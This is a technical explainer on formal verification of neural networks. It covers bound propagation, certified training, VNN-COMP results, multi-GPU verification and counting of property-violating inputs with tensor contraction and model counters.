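Fatnassi and colleagues measured the effect on five-layer networks with random weights, using 10 gigabytes of graphics memory. BERN-NN ran out of memory at 6 inputs, and the new format reached 25. With 20 gigabytes, the figures were 8 and 47. The saving depends on the number of terms staying moderate, but in the worst case that number grows exponentially. Unless every input is positive, finding the smallest and largest coefficients still requires going through every entry of the full tensor, which the program computes one at a time without storing.

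On six networks that control physical systems, the polynomial bounds were tighter than α-CROWN's in four cases and looser in two. In the first benchmark, the output range relative to the size of the input box was 1.72 for the polynomial method and 3.64 for α-CROWN. In the third, it was 0.84 and 0.74. The polynomial method was faster on five of the six networks. The comparison covered only the bounds, without branch and bound, and the networks had few inputs. A classifier of handwritten digits has 784 inputs, far more than the memory test covered.

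### Training for verifiability

Developers who can still change the network can also use certified training. Bound propagation computes an upper limit on the network's error over a box of inputs around each example, and training lowers that limit instead of the error on the example alone. The resulting weights make the relaxation fairly tight.

The last row of the table from Salman and colleagues shows the benefit of this training. For the network trained in this way, even the fast relaxation gave a robust error of 18.32%, close to the true 14.45%, and the exact solver finished every image within its one-hour limit. For the network trained against attacks at the same ε, the fast relaxation gave 71.34%, and the exact solver could only narrow the robust error to a range of 18 percentage points.

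Certified training reduces accuracy on unaltered images. In these 2019 experiments, the test error rose from 2.05% with ordinary training to 4.09% with certified training at ε = 0.1, 15.72% at ε = 0.2 and 39.22% at ε = 0.3. The network was very small, so these results are weak evidence of how much accuracy larger networks would lose.

Certified training can work with a loose relaxation. Salman and colleagues cite work from 2018 that trained networks with plain interval bounds and, after careful tuning, achieved the best verified accuracy of the time. Interval bounds are usually the loosest described here, but training can produce weights for which they are tight enough for a proof. The proof applies only to the network with those weights, so a developer who wants this advantage has to choose certified training before training the network.

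## Making bound-based verification run on larger networks

Certified training makes a network of a given size easier to verify, but how large a network the tools can handle is a separate question. The best evidence comes from the annual competition VNN-COMP, because its organisers run competing tools on the same queries.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Each query in VNN-COMP consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related queries are grouped into benchmarks, and the people who propose a benchmark choose its time limits, which in 2026 ranged from 20 seconds to about an hour per query. The organisers run the tools on rented machines of equal cost. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools used a machine with 32 virtual processor cores and one graphics processor (GPU) with 24 gigabytes of memory, and the other three used one with 64 cores and no GPU. A correct answer earns 10 points and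 a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right.

Eight teams entered the 2025 neural network verification competition, and one withdrew. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists 16 benchmarks in the regular track and nine in the extended track, which contains the benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted for. α,β-CROWN won, solving 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in the regular track. NeuralSAT, which combines bounds with techniques from logic solvers, solved 2,437, and PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, solved 2,092.

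The regular track grew to 24 benchmarks and 3,373 queries in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 queries (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved queries, and PyRAT came third with 2,679.

These totals depend heavily on the choice of queries. Almost a third of the 2026 queries (1,080) come from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN had already solved every query in that benchmark in 2025. Other benchmarks are harder than a random sample would be. For example, the proposers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses small photographs in 100 classes, left out the images for which plain CROWN could prove robustness. α,β-CROWN solved 64.5% of the remaining queries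 in 2025 and 80.0% in 2026, but the proposers pick the images at random, so part of the rise may come from a different selection.

The 2026 competition also included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting. It solved 1,551 queries, nearly half of the regular track, and about two thirds of these were counterexamples. On CIFAR-100 it found 33 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN, but no proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 127. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, so running out of time may explain some of the difference.

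### Why the number of parameters misleads

The table shows the share of queries that α,β-CROWN solved on eight of the 2025 benchmarks, ordered by the size of each benchmark's largest network. The figures come from Kaulen and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
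| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| Relusplitter | 13,000 to 625,000 | 5 to about 3,000 | 220 | 77.7% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |

The lowest share is for two vision transformers, which have almost 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG16. They use attention, the mechanism behind language models, which involves more kinds of nonlinear operation than a ReLU network. The proposers had made them easier to verify by limiting them to two or three layers and replacing one type of normalisation with another. The networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and the queries allow each pixel to change by 1/255 of the brightness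 range. As with CIFAR-100, the proposers removed the queries that plain CROWN could easily prove.

The number of inputs matters because a verifier can split the input box instead of the ReLUs. In the two-input example, cutting the square into four quarters is enough to prove the claim y ≤ 2.5. In the quarter where x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, h₁ is never negative and h₂ lies between −1 and 1, so CROWN gives

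y ≤ h₁ + h₂/2 + 1/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 2.5.

The quarter with x₁ positive and x₂ negative gives the same limit by symmetry, and the other two quarters give y ≤ 1. But halving a box along each of 3,072 inputs would produce 2³⁰⁷² smaller boxes. The lattice networks have only two inputs, so they are much easier to verify than you would expect from their 67 million parameters. Many of those parameters are also zero, because the proposer rewrote a branching network as an ordinary fully connected one.

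Perturbation size explains much of the result for VGG16 and MetaRoom. Some of the 18 VGG16 queries allow only a single pixel to change, while others allow the whole image to change. In MetaRoom, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Proofs for such small changes are valid, but they cover very little of what a moving robot's camera would see.

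Unstable ReLUs can make a query harder even when the function stays exactly the same. Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable and the outputs do not change. A simple rewriting of this kind uses the identity

h = ReLU(h − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − h) + 0.5.

In the example network at the input (0.5, 0) with radius 0.1, h₁ and h₂ lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so y = 2x₁ and the exact maximum is 1.2. Replacing each ReLU with the right-hand side of the identity gives four new ReLUs, all unstable, and the best upper bound from CROWN's lines is y ≤ x₁ + 0.7 ≤ 1.3. A verifier can therefore prove y ≤ 1.25 without splitting for the original network, but has to split for the rewritten one. The Relusplitter benchmark mixes rewritten networks with their originals, some of them from ACAS Xu, so its 77.7% figure doesn't isolate the effect of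 rewriting.

How a network is trained can affect verification more than its size or the perturbation radius. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used certified training on several image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The CIFAR-10 results were as follows.

| Radius in training and test | Width | Accuracy, unaltered images | Proved robust | Timeouts |
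|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Timeouts fell when the radius was four times as large, because training for the larger radius had produced different weights. For a fixed network, the larger radius would make the queries much harder. Part of the drop came from the extra misclassified images, which need no proof. But among correctly classified images, the standard-width network's timeout rate still fell from 7.9% to 2.3%. Training for the larger radius also lowered its accuracy by 26 percentage points. Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts at the smaller radius and made no difference at the larger one. Including two further networks for TinyImageNet, 2,994 of 60,000 queries timed out, using almost 35 days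 of computation.

### Distributing the work over two GPUs

A verifier can also run out of memory before it runs out of time. Standard implementations keep everything on one GPU, including the network's weights and the coefficients of CROWN's backward pass. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques for training large models to the software behind α,β-CROWN and tested them on two 48-gigabyte GPUs.

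One of these techniques is tensor parallelism, which divides each layer's matrix arithmetic across the GPUs. Despite its name, it is unrelated to tensor networks.

In the two-input example, one GPU would hold the weights leading into and out of the first ReLU, and the other GPU those of the second. Each would compute its own part of the upper limit:

- GPU 1: (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1
- GPU 2: (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1

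The GPUs then add their coefficients, which gives x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, the same bound as on one GPU. They have to add the coefficients before taking the maximum over the square. If each GPU first took the maximum of its own part, the total would be 2 + 2 = 4, no better than the interval bound.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the memory saving on a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, whose weights take up about 4 gigabytes. Peak memory per GPU fell by almost half, from 26,826 megabytes (MB) on one GPU to 13,513 MB on each of two.

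This scheme gives looser bounds on deeper networks. CROWN needs bounds for the hidden neurons, and computing them properly would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step. The implementation therefore uses interval bounds for these neurons, and the error grows from layer to layer. On networks with 256 neurons per layer, the output bounds differed from the single-GPU ones by less than 10⁻⁷ with two layers, by about 2.5 and 5.6 on two networks with four layers, and by up to 792 with six. The bounds remain sound, but a bound that has loosened by hundreds will rarely prove that one class scores higher than another.

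The alternative is to distribute only the storage of the weights, a technique called fully sharded data parallelism. With two GPUs, each stores half of every weight matrix. Just before computing a layer, both GPUs assemble its full matrix, and they delete the assembled copy afterwards. They carry out the same arithmetic as a single GPU would, so the bounds are identical to the last bit.

This saves less memory, because the coefficients stay whole on each GPU. Suppose a network has d layers of width h, the backward pass keeps C coefficient matrices in memory at once, and there are P GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate the peak on each GPU, counted in stored numbers, as

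- one GPU: (d + C)h²
- tensor parallelism: (d + C)h²/P
- weight storage only: (d/P + 1 + C)h²

With d = 8 and C = 2, a single GPU needs 10h². Distributing the weights over two GPUs lowers this to 7h², and adding more GPUs cannot lower it below 3h². The measured savings were 34–39% on networks with layers of 4,096 or 8,192 neurons. This is more than the formula predicts, so the formula is only a guide to the trend. The savings were negligible on networks with layers of 1,024 neurons or fewer.

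### Memory during branch and bound

Once the verifier starts splitting, α-CROWN's slopes take up more memory than the weights or the coefficients, because α-CROWN has to store them separately for every case the GPU is processing. For a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons, the weights took up 1.5 MB, while the slopes took up about 1.5 GB with 4,096 cases at a time. Distributing this network's weights over two GPUs saved no measurable memory, and exchanging data between the GPUs added 4 MB.

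A verifier can use less of this memory by processing fewer cases at once, but it then takes longer. Reducing the batch from 4,096 cases to 512 cut peak memory from 1,537 MB to 212 MB, but ten rounds of splitting then covered only 6,236 cases instead of 49,888. Memory comparisons can therefore mislead when batch sizes differ. In early runs, distributing the weights appeared to give a 27-fold memory advantage, until Vorobyov and Ilyushin noticed that the single-GPU program was automatically enlarging its batches. They fixed the batch size in their published comparisons. They name distributing the slopes as the next step.

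They also ran one of the competition's small vision transformers, with about 75,000 parameters, to check that the software handles transformers correctly on two GPUs. The limits matched those from one GPU bit for bit. The software needed three fixes first, because it had initially recorded the network's operations as if the batch size were always one. The model's weights occupy 0.3 MB, but memory use peaked at 1,020 MB on each GPU after ten rounds and 78 cases.

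### An easy query on a large network

The largest competition network in this study was a CIFAR-100 ResNet, a deep convolutional network with connections that skip layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin put its weights at about 95 MB, which would be about 24 million parameters at four bytes each, but both competition reports list the CIFAR-100 networks at 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, so the size is uncertain. The slopes used by α-CROWN took up more than 4 GB. On one robustness query, α-CROWN proved the property before any splitting, on both one GPU and two.

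This result shows that the software can process a network of that size, but it is weak evidence about harder queries on the same network, because the slow part of verification never began. If every ReLU is stable over the input box, one backward pass decides the query, however many parameters the network has. A few unstable ReLUs add little difficulty if the correct class leads by a wide margin, because loose bounds are then enough. A query with a narrow margin may need hundreds of thousands of cases. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN left 40 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries undecided after 100 seconds each, and a quick proof for another image does not show how long those would take.

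The query on the medium-sized CIFAR-100 network, by contrast, required splitting, and the test stopped after five rounds and 130 cases. Distributing the weights lowered peak memory by 3%, from 960 to 930 MB.

### What to ask about a "verified" network

A statement that a network with so many million parameters "has been verified" leaves out most of what determined how hard it was to verify. A buyer or reviewer should ask the following questions.

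- What is the property, and which inputs does it cover? For an image classifier, the answer should give the number of images, the radius and which pixels may change.
- Who chose the queries, and how many remained undecided? A supplier who reports only the proofs can make any tool look complete. The full account gives proofs, counterexamples and timeouts separately, with the time limit and the hardware.
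- How many of the proofs needed splitting? If none did, the results say little about inputs close to a decision boundary.
- Is the verified network the one in use? The competition's object detector is a version of YOLOv2 in which the proposers replaced the main part with a much smaller network. A proof for it does not apply to the original.
- How accurate is the network on ordinary inputs? The classifiers with the fewest timeouts in Kaulen's test misclassified more than 40% of unaltered images.
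- Does "verified" mean proved? In 2025 the tool NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries as verified, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200. One of NNV's methods for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees.

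## Counting violating inputs exactly by tensor contraction

A counterexample shows that a network violates a property, but not on how many inputs. Reluplex found violations of the ACAS Xu property about distant, slow intruders in 35 of 36 networks, but these yes-or-no results give no basis for choosing among the 35. Counting the violating inputs would provide one, and *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) lists choosing the safest of several flawed networks as one use of the count. Dividing the count by the number of allowed inputs also gives the probability of a violation, if all those inputs are equally likely.

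Checking inputs one by one is infeasible for all but tiny networks, since even 100 yes-or-no inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations. Tensor contraction can sometimes still count the violating inputs exactly, because it adds up large groups of combinations at once.

### From a formula to a tensor network

Model counting starts from a logical formula whose variables are either true (1) or false (0). The usual format is a list of clauses that must all be true, where each clause joins variables or their negations with "or". A small example is

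(a or b) and (not b or c).

Each clause becomes a tensor with one index per variable. An entry is 1 if those values make the clause true, and 0 otherwise. The tensor of the first clause has the rows (0, 1) for a = 0 and (1, 1) for a = 1. The tensor of the second has the rows (1, 1) for b = 0 and (0, 1) for b = 1. Contracting the shared index b gives this table:

| | c = 0 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0 | 1 |
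| a = 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each entry is the number of values of b that make the formula true for the given a and c. The entries add up to 4, so four of the eight assignments satisfy the formula.

The same calculation works for every formula of this kind. Each assignment corresponds to one entry in each clause tensor, and the product of these entries is 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise. Full contraction sums these products over all assignments, so it gives the number of satisfying assignments.

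An ordinary contraction joins only two tensors, which is enough for b in the example because b occurs in exactly two clauses. A variable with three or more occurrences needs a small tensor of its own. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) uses an equality tensor for each variable, with one index per occurrence. Its entries are 1 where all the indices agree and 0 elsewhere. For three occurrences, it is a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor with ones at (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). In the example, the equality tensor of b is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, while a and c each get the vector (1, 1), which sums over their values.

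A variable in 40 clauses would need an equality tensor with 2⁴⁰ entries. Strassle and Subercaseaux avoid such large tensors by joining many small equality tensors, which together force all copies of the variable to have the same value.

To count violations, the formula has to express that the input lies in X, that every neuron has the value the network computes, and that the output violates ψ. If the encoding leaves a neuron's variable free to be true or false, each violating input is counted twice. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) therefore counts only the different assignments to a chosen set of variables, and proves that under its encoding this count equals the number of violating inputs.

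### Contraction order and treewidth

Beyersdorff, Giesen and colleagues (2026), in *Proof Systems for Tensor-based Model Counting*, set out the basic counting algorithm. It lets any number of tensors share an index, so it needs no equality tensors. It goes through the variables in a chosen order and does the following for each:

1. Collect all the tensors that have this variable as an index.
2. Multiply them into one tensor, whose indices are all the variables that occur in any of them.
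3. Sum over the variable, and put the result back among the remaining tensors.

After the last variable, only the count is left.

The order in which variables are summed out can greatly affect the size of the tensors. With the 30 clauses (c or x₁), (c or x₂), and so on up to (c or x₃₀), summing over c first requires multiplying all 30 tensors into one with 31 indices, or about two billion entries. Summing over x₁ first involves only one tensor and leaves the vector (1, 2), because x₁ must be true if c is false and can have either value if c is true. The other xs give the same vector. Multiplying the 30 vectors entry by entry gives (1, 2³⁰), and summing over c gives 2³⁰ + 1. No tensor in this second calculation has more than four entries.

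Two variables are neighbours if they are indices of the same tensor. The amount of computation in each step depends on how many neighbours the variable has when it is summed out. The treewidth of the formula is the largest number of neighbours any variable has at that point, in the order that makes this maximum smallest. The 30 clauses above have treewidth 1. If the variables form a square grid and each shares a clause with the ones next to it, the treewidth equals the number of variables along one side. A 30 × 30 grid has 2⁹⁰⁰ assignments, but a good order needs tensors with only about 2³⁰ entries. Beyersdorff and colleagues proved that treewidth closely determines how long a calculation of this kind must be if the program stores every entry of its tensors.

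Since finding the best order is NP-hard, programs search for a good one. They can calculate how much computation an order needs from the sizes of the indices, without contracting anything. Johnnie Gray and Stefanos Kourtis developed "hyper-optimized" contraction, which runs several randomised methods for finding orders. Some of these repeatedly cut the network into parts that share few indices. The search adjusts the methods' settings based on how much computation their orders need, and keeps the order that needs the least. *Bond-dimension scaling of a local-refinement advantage over hyperoptimized tensor-network contraction* (2026) still uses this search as the baseline for a newer method. It compares the predicted amounts of computation on networks of size 500, but carries out contractions only up to size 100.

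If a good order still needs too much memory, the program can slice the network. It fixes an index at each of its values in turn, contracts the smaller network that remains, and adds the results. Fixing c in the 30-clause example gives two counts, 1 and 2³⁰. The *High Level* page of the documentation for cotengra, the software that carries out hyper-optimized search, describes this option. Slicing saves memory but repeats work, since each sliced index with two values doubles the number of contractions.

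For formulas with high treewidth, contraction is impractical even in the best order. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that there is a faster way in principle. As Strassle and Subercaseaux restate it, the theorem applies to tensor networks whose indices are all 0 or 1 and in which no tensor has too many indices. If the number of indices is proportional to σ, the contraction takes time 2 to the power of a constant times σ/√(log σ). For large enough σ, this is faster than any method whose exponent is proportional to σ. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a similar result, with a computer-checked proof, for counting the satisfying assignments of formulas with three variables per clause. Neither result helps with a real neural network so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer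 than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger formula.

### Tensor counters and other model counters

Other model counters extend the search techniques of logic solvers or compile the formula into a circuit from which the count is easy to compute. Kourtis et al. (2019) found that tensor contraction outperformed the leading counters by a significant margin on two families of hard counting problems. In the first, every clause has three variables, exactly one of which must be true. In the second, the task is to count the sets of nodes that touch every edge of a graph in which every node has three edges. Beyersdorff and colleagues report that, on wider benchmark collections, tensor counters are fastest for some formulas but not all.

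Beyersdorff and colleagues also compared the methods in theory, by treating the run of a counter as a proof that its answer is right. If every proof of a certain kind is long for some formula, every counter of that kind is slow on it. They found two exponential gaps:

- A tensor can be stored in full or as a list of its nonzero entries. The condition that 40 variables are all true has a single nonzero entry, but the full array has 2⁴⁰. On some formulas, tensor calculations with lists are exponentially shorter than any with full arrays.
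- An older proof system for model counting, MICE, can imitate every tensor calculation with modest overhead, and on some formulas its proofs are exponentially shorter than those of either tensor method.

So tensor contraction is not the strongest known method in theory. But the formulas behind these gaps were constructed to produce them, so they provide little evidence about how the methods compare on formulas from neural networks.

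### Binarized networks as counters

Binarized neural networks are the simplest to translate into logic because their weights and activations take only two values, usually −1 and +1. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the products and a constant b, and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 otherwise.

A product is +1 if the input agrees with the weight and −1 if it does not. With n inputs of which k agree, the sum of the products is k − (n − k) = 2k − n. The neuron therefore fires, meaning that it outputs +1, exactly when k > (n − b)/2. Rounding up to a whole number gives the rule

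fire if at least R inputs agree with their weights.

For three inputs and b = 0, k must exceed 1.5, so R = 2. Binarized networks usually also rescale each sum with constants that stay fixed after training. Jia and Rinard (2020) explain in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* that this rescaling only shifts the threshold, or turns "at least" into "at most" if the scale is negative.

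Binarized networks also avoid rounding errors, because their verification needs only whole-number arithmetic. Jia and Rinard built a logic solver that handles "at least R" rules directly. It answered yes-or-no robustness queries about binarized networks 338 to 2,441 times as fast as an exact verifier answered them for real-valued networks of the same architecture. In most cases, the binarized networks matched the real-valued networks' verified accuracy.

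### A neuron with three inputs

If we write the inputs as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, the neuron with R = 2 and all three weights equal to +1 fires when at least two inputs are 1. To count the input combinations that make it fire, we read x₁, x₂ and x₃ in turn and track how many are 1 so far. The states 0, 1 and "2 or more" are enough. The table shows how many input combinations lead to each state.

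| Inputs read | 0 | 1 | 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The neuron fires on 4 of the 8 inputs. Multiplying each row by the matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 2) gives the next row. The matrix's last entry is 2 because a count of "2 or more" stays there for both values of the next input.

This calculation contracts a tensor train. Each input has a 3 × 2 × 3 tensor whose indices are the old state, the input's value and the new state. An entry is 1 if that value leads from the old state to the new one, and 0 otherwise. Contracting the middle index with (1, 1) sums over both values and gives the matrix above. Contracting it with (1, 0) fixes the input at 0.

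Fixing inputs can restrict the count to a set X. For example, if the property is that the neuron must not fire when x₁ = 0, we fix x₁ at 0 and leave the others free. The states are then (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1), so one of the four allowed inputs violates the property. The same method computes probabilities. If each input is 1 with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the vector (0.9, 0.1) replaces (1, 1), and the neuron fires with probability 0.028, rather than the 0.5 that the plain count would give.

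The method scales very well for one neuron. With 784 inputs and R = 5, the full table of outputs has about 10²³⁶ entries, while the tensor train needs at most 784 tensors of 6 × 2 × 6 numbers, or 56,448 numbers.

### Several neurons need a joint count

A second neuron reads the same inputs with the weights +1, +1 and −1, also with R = 2, and it also fires on 4 of the 8 inputs. These two totals do not determine how often both neurons fire together. If the second neuron had the same weights as the first, both would fire together on the same 4 inputs, and if it had the opposite weights, they would never fire together.

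The program therefore has to track pairs of counts. After x₁ and x₂, which have the same weights in both neurons, one combination has led to the pair (0, 0), two have led to (1, 1) and one to (2, 2). The last input raises the first count if x₃ = 1 and the second count if x₃ = 0. The eight inputs end up as follows:

| Final pair of counts | Inputs | Neurons that fire |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 2 | neither |
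| (2, 1) | 2 | the first |
| (1, 2) | 2 | the second |
| (2, 2), where 2 means "2 or more" | 2 | both |

If the output neuron fires when at least one of the two hidden neurons does, it fires on 6 of the 8 inputs. This count is easy to check because the network computes "x₁ or x₂".

Each neuron's counter has R + 1 states, so a layer of W neurons can have (R + 1)ᵂ joint states, which is the bond dimension of the tensor train. Marzouk and colleagues write this factor as Rᵂ, which grows as follows.

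| Width W | R = 2 | R = 5 | R = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 3,125 | 3.1 × 10⁸ |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.8 million | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 9.5 × 10³³ |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.9 × 10⁶⁹ | 7.9 × 10¹⁶⁹ |

A computer can handle the 10 million states at width 10 and R = 5, or 60 million if we count six states per neuron. Each state has two successors, one per input value, so a count over 784 inputs takes about 10¹¹ simple steps. At width 20, storing one number for each of the 9.5 × 10¹³ states would take over 700 terabytes. Some joint states never occur, such as (0, 2) and (2, 0) in the example, and a program that leaves them out can handle somewhat larger cases.

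Assuming R = 5 is also optimistic. A neuron that reads all 784 pixels of a binarized digit image and has b = 0 needs at least 393 agreeing inputs, and ten such neurons give a factor of about 10²⁶. A small R requires sparse connections or special training. Jia and Rinard use both, setting many weights to zero and adding a training penalty that lowers R. The penalty alone made yes-or-no verification up to thousands of times faster.

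### Compiling a whole network into a tensor train

Marzouk and colleagues extend the counter to networks with many layers. They write each layer as a tensor network, then contract the layers from last to first into a single tensor train over the inputs. This compilation takes time Rᵂ multiplied by a polynomial in the depth and the number of inputs, so for a fixed width and R, the time grows only polynomially with depth.

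They also give a simpler route, which is easier to follow in the example:

1. List all the firing patterns of the first hidden layer. Two neurons have four.
2. Run the rest of the network on each pattern and record the output. The output neuron gives 0 if neither hidden neuron fires and 1 for the other three patterns.
3. Build the joint counter for the first hidden layer. In the example it has nine states.
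4. Label each final state with the output recorded for its pattern. Here four states get 0 and five get 1.

The result is a tensor train for the whole network. Contracting every input with (1, 1) gives 6. Step 2 needs 2ᵂ runs of the network, which is 1,024 at width 10 and about 10³⁰ at width 100.

Marzouk and colleagues use this construction to prove that computing exact SHAP values is tractable for a binarized network if both W and R are small. SHAP credits each input with a share of the model's output, according to how the output changes when that input joins different subsets of the others. One further contraction of the same train would count the violating inputs, but they did not carry out such counts.

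The same method also handles robustness queries. If X contains all inputs that differ from a given x₀ in at most k bits, one more counter can track the number of differing bits and discard an input once that number exceeds k. This multiplies the number of joint states by k + 1.

Limiting the depth instead of the width does not help. Marzouk and colleagues show that a network with a single hidden layer can encode any formula with three variables per clause. Each hidden neuron represents one clause and fires if at least one of the clause's three conditions holds. The output neuron fires only if all the hidden neurons do. The inputs that make it fire are exactly the formula's satisfying assignments, so an efficient counting algorithm for shallow networks of any width could also count satisfying assignments efficiently.

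### Approximate counts for wider networks

Baluta and colleagues give up exactness to reach wider networks. Their tool, NPAQ, returns an estimate r of the true count N such that

N/(1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε)N with probability at least 1 − δ.

The user picks ε and δ. If ε = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and the true count is 1,000, the estimate falls between 667 and 1,500 in at least 95% of runs.

NPAQ translates the network and the property into clauses and passes them to an approximate model counter. The counter randomly divides the satisfying assignments into groups of roughly equal size, lists one group with a logic solver, and multiplies its size by the number of groups. Counters often divide the assignments by whether the sum of some randomly chosen variables is even or odd. For example, the three-input neuron fires on 011, 101, 110 and 111. Two of these have an even x₁ + x₂, which gives an estimate of 2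 × 2 = 4, the true count. Three have an even x₁ + x₂ + x₃, so using that sum instead gives 3 × 2 = 6. Real counters use enough random conditions and repetitions to keep such errors within the guarantee.

Random sampling would need too many inputs to give this kind of guarantee in practice. If one input in 10¹² violates the property, a million random inputs will almost certainly include no violation, and the estimate will be zero. NPAQ's estimate must stay within the factor 1 + ε even then, because its logic solver searches for violations directly. The guarantee can still fail with probability δ, but this risk comes from the program's own random choices, not from an unlucky sample of inputs.

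Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on 84 binarized networks that classified handwritten digits or census records. The networks had one to three hidden layers of 50 to 200 neurons and between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each. Networks this wide are far too wide for the joint counter unless R is tiny.

The estimates also led to findings that yes-or-no answers would have missed. In one experiment, Baluta and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks trained using two defence methods to resist altered inputs, and found that the defended networks were less robust.

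### Counting for real-valued networks

A count for a binarized network does not carry over to a real-valued one. Marzari and colleagues point out that turning one kind of network into the other generally changes which inputs violate the property. They therefore count violations of the real-valued network directly, with an ordinary verifier and repeated splitting of the input box:

1. Ask the verifier whether the box contains a violation. If not, its violation rate is 0%.
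2. Otherwise, ask whether the box contains an input that satisfies the property. If not, its violation rate is 100%.
3. If it contains both, cut the box in half and treat each half in the same way.

Suppose, for example, that the two-input ReLU network must satisfy y ≤ 1 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The half of this square with x₁ < 0 contains no violations, and every input in the quarter with x₁ > ½ is a violation. The strip between them is mixed. Splitting it further leaves two mixed boxes with ½ ≤ |x₂| ≤ 1, which together make up an eighth of the square. The violation rate is now known to lie between 25% and 37.5%.

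The boundary between safe and violating inputs runs diagonally through both mixed boxes. Cutting each of them into four smaller squares halves the mixed area but doubles the number of mixed boxes. Every later round of cuts does the same, so the splitting never reaches the true rate of 31.25% exactly. Marzari and colleagues make the process end by limiting inputs to a fixed number of decimals, so their exact count is of points on a fine grid.

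For larger problems, CountingProVe approximates the count. It samples some violating inputs and cuts the box so that about half of them lie on each side. It then keeps one side at random and repeats the process until the remaining box is small enough to count exactly. Each violating input is kept with probability ½ at each cut, so doubling the final count once per cut gives the right total on average, even if the cuts split the violating inputs unevenly.

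A single run can give an estimate far above the true rate. CountingProVe therefore lowers each estimate slightly and takes the smallest of 350 runs as its lower bound. With the published settings, one run has up to a 98.6% chance of exceeding the true rate, but the chance that all 350 do is below 1%. Applying the same method to the safe inputs gives an upper bound. The table shows some of the results, with a limit of 24 hours for the exact count.

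| Network | Inputs | Exact violation rate | Time | CountingProVe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 ReLUs | 2 | 20.78% | 234 min | 19.7–22.6% | 42 min |
| 2 × 32 ReLUs | 5 | none | 24 h | 48.59–52.22% | 124 min |
| 2 × 32 ReLUs | 10 | none | 24 h | 74.25–77.23% | 300 min |
| ACAS Xu, slow-intruder property | 5 | none | 24 h | 2.35–5.22% | 240 min |

The exact count failed at five inputs on a network with only 64 ReLUs. This may be partly because its verifier dates from 2018. Today's tools would answer each query faster, but they would not reduce the number of mixed boxes, which grows quickly with the number of inputs. The joint counter can handle hundreds of inputs, because each adds only one tensor to the train, but it fails on wide layers.

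The CountingProVe intervals are narrow enough to be useful for rates near 50%, but on ACAS Xu they are wide relative to the rates. For five of the networks that violate the slow-intruder property, the intervals all overlap, so they do not show which is safest.

### The ARIA contraction project

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on applying fast contraction to neural networks. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page lists a closed project called "Hyper-optimised Tensor Contraction for Neural Networks Verification", led by Stefano Gogioso of Hashberg Ltd. The project appears to have published no paper, so there is no reported result on how large a network its methods can handle.

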